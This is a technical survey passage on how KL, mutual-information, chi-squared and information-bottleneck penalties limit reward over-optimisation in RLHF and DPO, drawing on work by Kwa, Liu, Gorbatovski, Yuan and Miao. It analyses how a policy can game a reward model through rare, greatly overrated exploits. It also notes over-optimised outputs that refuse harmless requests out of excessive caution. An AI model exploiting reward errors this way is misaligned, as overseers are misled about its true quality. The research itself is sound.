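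For a heavy-tailed reward, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as the threshold rises.

Suppose the probability that a reference response scores above t is 1/t³ for every t above 1, and take c = 10.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above it after the change | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 14.9 | 1.06 |
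| 1,000 | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15.0 | 0.0003 |

At a threshold of 1,000, a gain of 10 in reward would require 9.9 nats of KL divergence with an exponential tail, exp(−t), and about 5,000 nats with a bell curve of standard deviation 1.

True reward hardly changes if its own tail is light. At 0.0003 nats, the square-root law allows a gain of at most 0.024 standard deviations in a bell-shaped true reward. The policy gains 15 points of proxy reward by producing a greatly overrated response once in every 100,000 attempts, and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Lowering the KL limit doesn't help, because a policy within the new limit can still gain proxy reward from equally rare exploits.

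Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without bound as β falls. The formula for π* shows why. When the proxy is true reward plus error, exp(r/β) splits into one factor for each. Since the two are independent under the reference model, the policy has the same distribution of true reward as it would without the error, which only adds to the KL divergence. This argument requires exp(r/β) to have a finite average, which rules out some distributions that Kwa and colleagues count as light-tailed, such as those with exponential tails, for which the penalised objective has no maximum once β is small enough.

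Independence is a demanding assumption, and Kwa and colleagues give an example to show that unbiased errors with light tails aren't enough. Suppose true reward follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad responses, but makes large random errors, averaging zero at every level of quality, on responses within one standard deviation of the average. The highest scores then go mostly to middling responses with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores never yields more than about one standard deviation of true reward.

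### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Most of the reward distributions looked close to bell curves. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify but consistent with a light tail.

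Random samples reveal little about very rare events, so the researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scores too highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for ordinary responses, and its log probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would drift by 13.35 nats and gain only 0.026 in average reward. Under the square-root law, the same drift could raise reward by more than five standard deviations.

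This is reassuring for these two models, but it doesn't rule out heavy-tailed errors in others. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and the test measured the tails of the reward, which are only indirect evidence about the tails of the error. A language model with a length limit has finitely many responses, so its rewards can't be strictly heavy-tailed. The practical question is whether they behave that way over the range that training can reach.

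Light tails are not enough to keep true reward from falling, since Gao and colleagues saw it fall anyway. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on true quality, and that the policy learns features that the reward model scores highly but people don't like.

The theorem for heavy tails also proves only that harmful policies exist. Training may not reach them, because PPO can reinforce only responses that it samples. If a response has a probability of one in a billion, a run that samples a few million will probably never produce it, unless reinforcing intermediate responses makes it more likely. Kwa and colleagues expect that reward and KL would more likely grow together under a fixed β. They consider failure more likely when developers cap KL or adjust β to hold KL at a target. A bounded reward prevents the problem, though clipping the reward can cause harm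 when extreme outcomes matter, as in financial returns.

### The same construction under a mutual-information penalty

A penalty that lowers the mutual information between prompt and response gives even less protection. Take a policy that copies the reference model but, with probability ε, gives an exploit instead. Because this choice doesn't depend on the prompt,

I(prompt; response) ≤ (1 − ε) × I_ref + ε × I(prompt; exploit)

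where I_ref is the reference model's own mutual information between prompt and response. If a single exploit works on every prompt, the last term is zero and the penalty is no higher than the reference model's. If every prompt needs its own exploit, the last term is at most ε times the entropy of the prompts. With 10,000 equally common prompts and ε = 1%, that comes to 0.09 nats.

This bound does not depend on the exploit's probability under the reference model. An exploit worth t points, given with probability c/t, adds about c to the average proxy reward and at most (c/t) × log 10,000 to the mutual information. The added penalty therefore goes to zero as t grows, whatever the tail of the reward distribution. In the bell-curve case, exceeding a threshold of 1,000 one time in 100 adds about 5,000 nats of KL but increases the mutual-information penalty by at most 0.09β.

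Kwa and colleagues' construction therefore also applies to the mutual-information objective, where it requires exploits with very large rewards but not heavy tails. Their positive result for light tails does not apply, because it relies on a fixed reference model to make extreme errors rare, and the mutual-information objective has no such model. Limiting the reward would cap the damage, but the optimal policy can still prefer an exploit that scores below the correct answer, as in the earlier example of a useless response H.

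### Removing the KL penalty or strengthening it

If a KL penalty works like early stopping, a short run may not need one. In Sun and colleagues' LoRA experiments, runs without a penalty outperformed those with the standard one throughout training, and most settings stopped improving after about 100 steps. Replacing the penalty with heavy dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, gave about the same win rate as removing it.

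Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA is itself a strong regulariser, since it leaves most of the network unchanged. They could not test this because they lacked the hardware to repeat the comparison with all parameters trainable. They also found that PPO made responses less factual and that LoRA largely avoided this. Win rate alone would not have revealed the drop in factuality, so removing the penalty can look harmless on one measure of true reward but not on another.

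Chi-squared preference optimisation takes the opposite approach and makes the constraint stronger. The term that Huang and colleagues add to the KL divergence is the chi-squared divergence. With u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), it is

χ² = average of (u − 1)² over responses from the reference model

Squaring imposes a very large penalty for making rare responses much more likely. In the heavy-tailed example with a threshold of 1,000, the policy makes the exploits 10 million times more likely. The KL divergence is 0.15 nats, but χ² is about 100,000.

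A standard inequality, Cauchy-Schwarz, turns this into a guarantee:

gain in average reward ≤ (standard deviation of reward under π_ref) × √χ²

In the same example, the reward's standard deviation is 0.87, so no policy can gain 15 points with χ² below about 300, although the KL divergence for that gain can be made as small as desired. The χ² guarantee fails only if the reward's variance is infinite, which requires a much heavier tail than is needed to make the KL penalty fail.

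The method uses this divergence in a version of DPO. Under Wu and colleagues' formula for the optimal policy, the implicit reward changes from β log u to β(log u + 2u), apart from a constant that cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. When u is large, the 2u term dominates, so a much smaller increase in the chosen response's probability can fit the annotators' preference.

The drawback is that rare good responses, like rare exploits, need a far larger reward advantage than under KL alone. A developer could lower β to compensate, so a comparison at equal β would mostly measure how tightly each penalty constrains the model. Wu and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues found less over-optimisation with this penalty than with KL alone. The theorems Wu and colleagues prove give the same rate of learning for every suitable divergence, so they don't favour either penalty.

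### Drift and forgetting

Developers also limit drift to preserve abilities that the reward doesn't measure. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal's *RL's Razor*, summarised in *Lecture 10* of Lambert's post-training course, measured how much models forgot while learning a new task. Forgetting closely followed KL(π_ref || π) on the new task's prompts, with an R² of 0.96. This is the forward KL, the opposite direction from the usual penalty. It is convenient because it requires no data from the old tasks.

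They also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning at the same performance on the new task. Many policies can solve a task, and reinforcement learning tended to find ones close to the starting model. In their ablation, training on the model's own responses accounted for the whole difference.

When the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, reinforcement learning plausibly drifts less from the reference model than supervised fine-tuning does. The closest policy that is always correct is the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out. Reinforcement learning approximates this policy because it reinforces correct answers that the model already gives, whereas supervised fine-tuning can train the model on answers it would almost never have written.

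In a study that Lambert also describes, Chu and colleagues trained a model to navigate using directions such as north and east, then tested it with left and right. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the left-and-right version from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%.

Reinforcement learning can still make a model lose abilities. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train three small models on mathematics problems with an automatic checker. Accuracy on a single attempt rose on all four benchmarks for all three models, but the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts fell in 10 of the 12 cases. On the Minerva benchmark, for example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single-attempt accuracy rose from 11.6% to 29.4%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 66.9% to 60.7%.

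Training on some problems made correct answers to others less likely. Problems that the model could already solve dominated the updates, because it rarely sampled correct answers to harder ones. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the usual reverse KL penalty can't prevent this, because it increases only slightly when the policy drops a response that was already rare. Their argument rests on reasoning, and they did not test it across values of β.

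Their own method trains only on problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong, and replaces reverse KL with forward KL. When many attempts were allowed, it beat GRPO in all 12 cases and the untrained model in 9. Because the method changes both the training problems and the penalty, the results don't show how much forward KL contributed.

### Why reasoning models dropped the penalty

Early RLHF systems adjusted β to keep the KL divergence near a target. The first work to apply RLHF to language models, as Lambert recounts, raised β by up to 2% per update when the KL was above the target and lowered it when the KL was below. Developers later moved to a small fixed β. Many recipes for training reasoning models on program-checked answers now use no KL penalty at all. GLM-5's developers removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and the recipes for Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a KL penalty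 nor a reference model.

Lambert's main explanation is that program-checked rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. If a checker accepts only correct answers, a penalty has less to protect against.

Long responses also make the penalty large. Drift of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over a 10,000-token chain of reasoning. At β = 0.04, a penalty on the total subtracts 4 points from the reward, while a correct answer adds only 1. The theoretically optimal policy would avoid most of this drift, but in real training there is no way to know in advance which changes of wording are useful. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run a reference model.

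For TMax, a training recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his co-workers found that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward. They chose β = 0, which removes the penalty. Collapses were more common in tasks that took more than 10 turns and did not occur in tasks that took fewer than 5.

On such tasks, the drift that destabilises training is mostly between the policy that generated a response and the one being updated. The policy can be updated several times before a long task finishes. The software that generates text can also give slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model, even with identical parameters. Updates then rely on probability ratios that may be badly wrong.

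PPO limits this kind of drift by clipping the ratio for each token, but the ratio is a poor measure of how much the policy has changed. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the ratio is 10, well outside a typical clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, although only 0.09% of the probability has moved. If a token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.75, the ratio is 0.83 and PPO doesn't clip it, although 15% of the probability has moved. DPPO (Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization) instead measures the amount of probability moved, known as total variation, and excludes tokens from the update when that amount is too large. GLM-5 and Kimi K3 also exclude tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two policies.

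These methods limit the size of each step but not the total distance from the starting model. Lambert presents as healthy a reinforcement-learning run of OLMo-2-7B with no KL penalty (β = 0), in which the verifiable reward climbed over about a million responses while the KL divergence from the reference rose and then fluctuated. With a learned reward model, the lack of a penalty would let the policy move past the peak that Gao and colleagues measured.

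## Can the fixed reference model be replaced by a learned prior?

The DPO derivation still holds when another distribution replaces the reference model. But learning that distribution amounts to a mutual-information penalty only if it does not depend on the prompt, and minimising the preference loss is a poor way to learn it. The closest experiments update the reference model to follow the policy during training. This often raises benchmark scores, but the policy usually drifts further from the original model.

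### The MI-DPO loss

MI-DPO, Tutunov and colleagues' variant of DPO, starts from the joint form of the mutual-information penalty, in which a policy π and a prior q jointly maximise reward minus β × average KL(π(·|x) || q). The best prior is the policy's average response distribution, π̄, so this objective penalises the mutual information between prompt and response.

To get a loss for preference pairs, Tutunov and colleagues hold q fixed and repeat DPO's derivation with q in place of π_ref. With sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the loss for one pair is

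−log sigmoid(β log [π(y_c|x)/q(y_c)] − β log [π(y_r|x)/q(y_r)])

If q is π̄, each log-ratio is the response's pointwise mutual information with the prompt, and the loss controls the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' log-ratios. At β = 0.1, if 73% of annotators prefer the chosen response, the loss is lowest at a gap of 10 nats. If the gap is already 20 nats, training will narrow it, even though most annotators prefer the chosen response.

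### How a choice of prior recovers other methods

Tutunov and colleagues show that particular priors turn this loss into eight existing ones. The table gives five of them, leaving out constants that cancel between the two responses. L is the number of tokens in the response.

| Method | Change from DPO | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | π_ref |
| DICE | Trains in rounds | The policy from the previous round |
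| R-DPO | Adds a length penalty λ per token | π_ref × exp(−λL/β) |
| SimPO | Drops the reference, averages over tokens, adds a margin γ | π^(1 − 1/L) × exp(γ/2β) if chosen, × exp(−γ/2β) if rejected |
| Token-level DPO | Adds a forward KL term for each token | π_ref × exp(−S), where S adds up the forward KL from π_ref to π at each position in the response |

For R-DPO, inserting the prior into one log-ratio gives

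β log [π(y|x)/q(y)] = β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + λL

Subtracting the rejected response's value from the chosen one's gives DPO's expression plus λ(L_c − L_r), which is R-DPO's loss. Under this prior, each extra token multiplies a response's probability by exp(−λ/β). With β = 0.1, λ = 0.01, a chosen response of 200 tokens and a rejected one of 100, the length term is 1. Before any training, the loss therefore assigns the annotator's choice a probability of 73%, compared with 50% under DPO. Because the length term already accounts for part of the preference, the pair's initial effect on the policy is about half as large as under DPO.

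SimPO scores a response by its average log probability per token and requires the chosen response to win by the margin γ. Its prior gives

chosen: β log [π(y_c|x)/q(y_c)] = (β/L_c) log π(y_c|x) − γ/2

rejected: β log [π(y_r|x)/q(y_r)] = (β/L_r) log π(y_r|x) + γ/2

The difference is (β/L_c) log π(y_c|x) − (β/L_r) log π(y_r|x) − γ, which is the expression inside SimPO's sigmoid. The paper's appendix has a sign error at this step that would cancel γ, but the final formula is correct.

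This odd prior is almost the policy itself, since for a 200-token response it is the policy's own probability raised to the power 0.995. It also depends on which response the annotator chose, so Tutunov and colleagues have to assume that no response wins one comparison and loses another for the same prompt. That rules out pairs drawn from a ranking of three responses, because the middle response beats one and loses to the other.

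### Where the mutual-information argument breaks down

The link to mutual information requires a prior that is the same for every prompt, and none of the eight recovered priors meets this requirement. If the prior can depend on the prompt, the best prior for any policy is the policy itself. The KL divergence is then zero, so the joint objective just maximises reward, with no penalty at any β. In the earlier refrigerator example, the policy would always give the padded answer.

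DPO and R-DPO penalise KL divergence from a prompt-dependent prior, and writing them in this form doesn't make them mutual-information penalties. The derivation of their losses is still valid, because DPO's algebra treats each prompt separately and works for any fixed prior. The derivation is less well justified for five of the eight methods, including SimPO and token-level DPO, because their priors contain the policy being trained. These priors change with every update, so the formula for the optimal policy no longer gives an explicit target.

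Recovering a method in this way also reveals little about it, because the framework can recover any loss that puts a difference of scores, f(x,y_c) − f(x,y_r), inside the sigmoid. Setting the prior q(y|x) to π(y|x) exp(−f(x,y)/β) makes β log (π/q) equal to f. The methods that Tutunov and colleagues leave out, such as CPO and ORPO, have additional terms, and the framework would need extra constraints to cover them.

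Learning the prior through the preference loss causes a more serious problem, because the loss can fall without any change in the policy. Suppose the policy and the prior each give the chosen and rejected responses equal probability. The loss is then log 2, or 0.693. If only the prior changes, so that it makes the rejected response e⁵⁰ times as likely as the chosen one, then at β = 0.1 the expression inside the sigmoid becomes 5 and the loss falls to 0.007. The pair now has almost no effect on the policy.

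A prior that ignores the prompt can do this too, because most responses in a preference dataset are distinct and the prior can give each its own probability. The preference loss moves the prior q towards the responses that annotators rejected, whereas the joint reward objective would have moved it towards the policy's average distribution over responses.

Tutunov and colleagues argue for joint training because minimising the loss over both π and q gives a value at least as low as minimising over π with any fixed q. This is true of any function of two variables, and the example shows that a lower loss need not mean a better policy. They restrict both distributions to compact sets, which can keep the loss above zero but doesn't remove the incentive. It would be safer to alternate, as Blahut-Arimoto does, between training q on the policy's own responses without their prompts and training the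 policy with q held fixed.

The paper, dated January 2025, reports no experiments. Tutunov and colleagues describe it as a work in progress and say they plan extensive tests.

### A fixed prior that ignores the prompt

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) reports the closest test of MI-DPO's prior. Liu, Liu and Cohan trained a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 preference pairs scored by GPT-4. In one variant of DPO, they used the starting model's probability for the response without the prompt as the prior. They derived this loss by asking how well a response predicts its instruction, and show that it is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a prompt-free prior.

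On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares each response with its own, the starting model had a length-corrected score of 7.57. Ordinary DPO scored 16.25, the prompt-free prior 13.63, and a loss with no reference 12.84, each at its best β. With 804 test prompts, each score has a sampling error of roughly one point, so the gap between DPO and the prompt-free prior is probably real, but the gap between the prior and the reference-free loss may not be.

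We would expect the lower score from the identities for mutual information, because a penalty towards a prompt-free prior penalises matching a response to its prompt, while DPO's reference model already does much of this matching. The one difference between this test and MI-DPO is that the prior stayed fixed and need not resemble the policy's average responses.

Dropping the reference model made responses about twice as long as DPO's. Liu and colleagues traced this to the token that ends a response. Without a reference, training changed that token's probability more overall but distinguished less between chosen and rejected responses. The reference-free policy gave the chosen response the higher probability in 69.7% of pairs, compared with 60.5% for DPO, but it wrote worse responses.

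### The strength and choice of the reference

Liu and colleagues also varied β in ordinary DPO, with the starting model as the reference.

| β | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate text |

Developers of two well-known models had used a β of 0.1, but the best values here were five to ten times smaller. Halving β below its best value lowered Mistral's score by four points, and going from 0.02 to 0.01 left Tulu below its starting score. At small β, a few tokens became far less likely, some by a factor of about 22,000 on average, and the token that ends a response fell the most. A penalty on whole responses can allow this because it limits the total log-ratio, not the largest change to any one token.

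The researchers then tried models stronger than the starting model as the reference. Mistral-7B scored 16.25 with its starting model as the reference, 20.25 with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and only 15.37 with the much stronger Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The order was reversed for Tulu, which derives from Llama 2. Llama-3 raised its best score from 10.46 to 11.17, while the Mistral reference lowered it to 7.85. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference must resemble the model in training, but two models and two references are weak evidence for a general rule.

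Copying the reference probably explains much of the gain. With the stronger Mistral reference, the best β was 1, and β = 10 still gave 18.74. At β = 10, the loss for a pair flattens once the policy's log-odds for the chosen response are a fraction of a nat above the reference's, so the policy mostly learns to reproduce the reference's odds. The reference scored 20.55, and no policy trained with it did better.

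### References that follow the policy

Trust-region DPO (TR-DPO) starts with the usual reference and updates it during training. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, tested two rules. The hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. The soft update mixes their parameters after every step:

new reference = α × policy + (1 − α) × old reference

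Copying the policy into the reference model during training is meant to counter the flattening of DPO's loss. Each pair's effect on the policy is proportional to 1 minus the probability that the loss assigns to the annotator's choice. Once that probability reaches 95%, the pair has a tenth of its initial effect. DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, which moves probability to text outside the data, and a flat loss can't easily reverse this. The copy sets every log-ratio to zero, which restores each pair's initial effect.

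Gorbatovski and colleagues illustrated this with a tiny network that could produce nine sequences, training it on a single preference pair. On average over 100 runs, DPO moved some probability to sequences outside the pair, while both forms of TR-DPO moved it to the chosen sequence.

Updating the reference also changes the optimal policy. Suppose the policy reaches its optimum before each hard update. The first stage ends at π_ref exp(r/β), rescaled. This policy becomes the reference for the second stage, which ends at π_ref exp(2r/β), and stage k ends at π_ref exp(kr/β). A fixed reference with weight β/k has the same optimum. In the refrigerator example, four stages at β = 1 would raise the padded answer from 5.6% to 89.5%, just as β = 0.25 does. In theory, then, hard updates weaken the penalty, and any other benefit must come from the training path.

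The soft update further weakens the reference's restraint on the policy. If the mixing happens after every step, as the paper describes, α = 0.6 gives a reference that trails the policy by less than one step on average. Such a reference barely restrains the policy. This is close to the case where the best prompt-dependent prior is the policy itself.

The experiments show that the reference can follow the policy too closely. With the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on a summarisation dataset, α = 0.6 beat DPO by 46.6% to 41.2% in GPT-4's judgement (the rest were ties), but α = 0.8 lost by 19.0% to 75.4%. Hard updates every 512 steps won by 47.4% to 42.0%, but updates every 64 steps lost by 30.4% to 59.6%. The larger Llama-3-8B, however, worked well with α = 0.8 and with hard updates every 32 steps, and its training became unstable only at α = 0.9 or with updates more often than every 16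 steps.

Across three sizes of Pythia, two datasets and both update rules, TR-DPO won more comparisons than it lost in 8 of 12 settings. Each setting used only 500 prompts, so many of the differences are within sampling error. The summarisation runs also last only about 573 steps (73,396 pairs in batches of 128), so τ = 512 replaces the reference just once, near the end. These results are therefore weak evidence for a reference that adapts throughout training.

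The gains were larger on Llama-3-8B. The AlpacaEval 2 scores below are corrected for length. "Base" models had only supervised fine-tuning on public chat data, and "Instruct" is Meta's own tuned version.

| Method | Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Base, Arena-Hard | Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 15.9 | 40.3 | 32.6 |
| TR-DPO, soft | 27.3 | 21.3 | 43.5 | 34.7 |
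| TR-DPO, hard | 27.7 | 20.2 | 42.8 | 32.4 |

Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO scores from an earlier paper whose setup they had copied, which may have exaggerated their method's advantage. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, tuned the learning rate and β for each method they reproduced. Their results suggest the advantage was exaggerated but still support a gain over DPO. On the Base model, they report AlpacaEval 2 scores of 24.3 for DPO, six points above the borrowed score, and 31.8 for TR-DPO. TR-DPO also led by 5.8 points on the Instruct model and by 2.3 and 1.4 points on two versions of Mistral-7B.

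Higher scores could simply reflect more drift. To check this, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on dialogue data at several values of β and plotted quality against KL divergence from the original reference. GPT-4 rated quality on 150 provocative prompts. At low KL, DPO and TR-DPO were about equal. As KL rose, DPO's quality started to fall while TR-DPO's kept rising to a higher peak. TR-DPO at β = 0.03 was rated clearly better than DPO at β = 0.01, though both had drifted about equally far. TR-DPO also gave higher probability to both the chosen and the rejected responses, which suggests that less probability had moved to text outside the data.

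If this is right, TR-DPO does more than lower β. But the researchers chose α and τ for this comparison partly because those settings had done well on the same ratings.

An experiment in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* is less favourable to TR-DPO. The paper introduces ε-DPO, which keeps the reference fixed and adjusts β for each pair. ε-DPO extrapolates between the reference and the current policy to estimate how the odds of the chosen response would change if β were slightly smaller or larger. If the odds rise steadily in one direction, it moves β that way. On the same kind of dialogue data, with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and a reward model as judge, both forms of TR-DPO drifted further than DPO and scored below ε-DPO at equal KL.

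That comparison is biased because it comes from the developers of a rival method, and it doesn't show that TR-DPO is worse than DPO at equal KL. In published results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ε-DPO leads soft-update TR-DPO by 46.4 to 43.5 when scores are corrected for length, but trails it by 44.9 to 46.8 when they aren't.

### Pairs on which the reference prefers the rejected response

If the reference misleads training only on some pairs, updating the whole reference changes more than necessary. Yuan and colleagues study pairs where the reference gives the rejected response the higher probability. In their example, rescaled to β = 0.1, the reference favours the rejected response by 30 nats, and training has reduced the policy's preference for it to 10 nats. The policy still favours the rejected response, but it has improved by 20 nats relative to the reference, so DPO's weight on the pair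 has dropped to 12%, an effect they call premature satisfaction. A loss without a reference would give the pair a weight of 73%.

But this is partly what a KL penalty is meant to do. The optimal policy should favour the chosen response only if its reward advantage exceeds 0.1 × 30 = 3, meaning at least 95% of annotators would choose it. Whether DPO stops too early depends on whether the label or the reference is more reliable.

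Such pairs are common. Yuan and colleagues found that they made up about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs, even when the reference had already been preference-trained with SimPO. The ranking figures from Liu and colleagues imply 56% for their fine-tuned Mistral model. Length may explain some of these cases. Every added token lowers a response's total probability, so a reference will often rank a long chosen response below a short rejected one, regardless of quality.

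HyPO, proposed by Yuan and colleagues, sets the reference model's preference to zero when that model favours the rejected response, and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. In MI-DPO's terms, the prior then gives the two responses equal probability. Like SimPO's prior, it depends on which response was labelled as preferred. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO can amplify a labelling error when the reference model is right.

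With the same starting model and settings, HyPO beat DPO in 55.9% of direct comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. The share of evaluation pairs on which the policy favoured the chosen response rose from 55.9% to 60.4%. HyPO's advantage was larger in the main results, with an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, but there it also had a reference already trained with SimPO and an extra margin in the loss.

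Removing those two additions cut HyPO's average lead over DPO across the two Llama-3 models from 8.9 points to 4.7, so ignoring the reference on misleading pairs accounts for about half of the gain. Without the stronger reference, HyPO's length-corrected scores were 29.3 on the Base model and 45.3 on Instruct, below the 31.8 and 46.7 that Yuan and colleagues report for TR-DPO.

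## Does a penalty in an information-bottleneck space do better than a KL penalty?

In the most direct comparison, policies trained with an information-bottleneck penalty beat KL-penalised policies for all four base models and on all four sets of test prompts. The margin was wide on requests for help and narrow on prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. But the new penalty's developers ran the comparison and picked β by hand, and a weaker KL penalty might have closed much of the gap in helpfulness.

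While TR-DPO changes the model from which developers measure drift, an information-bottleneck penalty changes how they measure it. The penalty compares responses by their positions in a space inside the reward model rather than by their probabilities. Training this space raises one mutual information and lowers another, but the penalty itself is a geometric distance.

### How InfoRM builds the space

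*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces the reward model that supplies the information-bottleneck space, also called InfoRM. An ordinary reward model computes its score from a large internal representation of the prompt and response. InfoRM first compresses that representation into a short list of numbers, the latent S. An encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number, the model samples the number from the corresponding normal distribution, and a small network computes a score from the list. Sampling adds noise, so two responses remain distinguishable only if the encoder places their means far enough apart.

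Let X be the text that the reward model reads, and Y the annotator's choice between two responses. Training aims to raise I(S;Y), the information that the latent carries about the choice, and to lower I(X;S|Y), the information it carries about the text beyond what the choice reveals:

maximise I(S;Y) − κ × I(X;S|Y)

Here κ is the weight on compression. Developers train the reward model before reinforcement learning begins, so the policy does not appear in this objective. A mutual-information penalty on prompts and responses acts on the policy instead.

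Nobody can compute either term exactly for text, so Miao and colleagues maximise a lower bound, which takes three steps to derive:

1. The latent depends only on the text, so I(X;S|Y) equals I(X;S) − I(S;Y) and cannot exceed I(X;S).
2. I(X;S) cannot exceed the average KL divergence from the latent's distribution for each text to any fixed prior. This is the earlier identity for prompt-independent priors, with texts in place of prompts and latents in place of responses. The prior here is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension.
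3. I(S;Y) equals H(Y) − H(Y|S), and H(Y|S) cannot exceed the average loss of any model that predicts the choice from the latent. The Bradley-Terry model serves as that predictor.

The resulting loss for one preference pair, with N(0,1) standing for the prior, is

−log sigmoid(r_c − r_r) + κ × [KL(p(S|x,y_c) || N(0,1)) + KL(p(S|x,y_r) || N(0,1))]

where r_c and r_r are the scores computed from the two latents. The first term is the ordinary reward-model loss. The first step of the derivation changes the target only slightly. At κ = 0.1, replacing I(X;S|Y) with I(X;S) is equivalent to keeping the original objective and using a weight of 0.11.

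The KL term sets a price for each feature of a response. In one dimension, a latent with mean m and standard deviation s has a KL divergence from the prior of

½ × (m² + s² − 1 − log s²)

Suppose the encoder marks chosen responses with a mean of 1 and rejected ones with a mean of −1, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The bottleneck term is then 0.82 nats per response, which adds 0.16 to the loss for the pair at κ = 0.1. A feature that always predicts the annotator's choice can lower the preference loss by up to 0.69, so encoding it can reduce the total loss. In WebGPT, annotators chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time, so length alone could lower the preference loss by less than 0.01, and encoding it this way would increase the total loss.

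This explains how a bottleneck can reduce length bias even though length helps predict preferences. It also means that the loss treats a spurious feature and a genuine one alike if both predict annotators' choices equally well, which limits the approach.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of the work, compared the accuracy of InfoRM and a standard reward model. On four benchmarks unlike the training data, InfoRM was more accurate with every base model, by 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points (2.0 on average). On held-out pairs from the training datasets, the two were within half a point of each other in seven of eight cases. With Llama2-7B, policies trained on InfoRM also wrote shorter responses than those trained on the standard model.

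The 2024 paper tested whether better accuracy reduces over-optimisation. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model stood in for true reward. Miao and colleagues reversed a quarter of its labels to simulate disagreement among annotators. With a standard reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, true reward fell late in training while proxy reward kept rising, whereas both rose throughout with InfoRM. Adding a KL penalty to the standard model helped up to β = 0.001, but larger values lowered the final true reward, and no setting matched InfoRM.

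Both papers also quote a theoretical bound on InfoRM's generalisation error. The bound applies to new samples from the distribution used to fit the reward model, but reinforcement learning moves responses away from that distribution. It contains the square root of the logarithm of I(X;S), which is undefined when I(X;S) is below 1 nat.

### Distance from the reference responses

To measure drift in the latent space, Miao and colleagues compute the latents of many reference-model responses and fit a single bell-shaped cloud to them, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The drift of a new response with latent s is its Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the cloud:

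D(s) = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)]

This distance counts standard deviations and takes account of correlations. Imagine a latent with two coordinates, one that rises with the amount of detail in a response and one that rises with how much of the question it covers. (Real latent coordinates have no such labels.) Among reference responses, let both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.8, because detailed answers usually cover more of the question. For a response at (a, b), the formula becomes

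D² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36

| Response | Position | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed and complete | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.11 |
| Detailed but off the point | (2, −2) | 2.83 | 6.32 |

Both responses are the same straight-line distance from the centre, but the second's Mahalanobis distance is three times larger because its combination of features is rare among reference responses.

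Miao and colleagues found that over-optimised responses tend to be outliers by this measure. They used GPT-4 to label a response as over-optimised if it was very repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. When asked about odd Christmas traditions, for example, one policy gave a few and then added sentence after sentence of good wishes. Across four base models and 15 datasets, the responses labelled over-optimised lay much further from the reference cloud than other responses from the same policy.

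The pattern depended on both the space and the distance measure. In the latent space of a standard reward model, outliers were not reliably over-optimised. In InfoRM's space, straight-line distance and the angle between latents failed to separate over-optimised responses from the rest, at least on the one model and dataset for which Miao and colleagues show the comparison. They present the separation in plots and don't report what share of over-optimised responses a distance threshold would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. GPT-4's three criteria also leave out fluent false claims and flattery, so the evidence covers only some kinds of over-optimisation.

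### What the penalty controls

The penalty, which Miao and colleagues call IBL (information-bottleneck latent regularisation), subtracts this distance from the reward:

average of r(x,y) − γ × D(s)

With γ = 0.1, the two responses in the table lose 0.21 and 0.63 points. The formula compares every response with the same cloud, regardless of prompt, whereas a KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model's responses to the same prompt.

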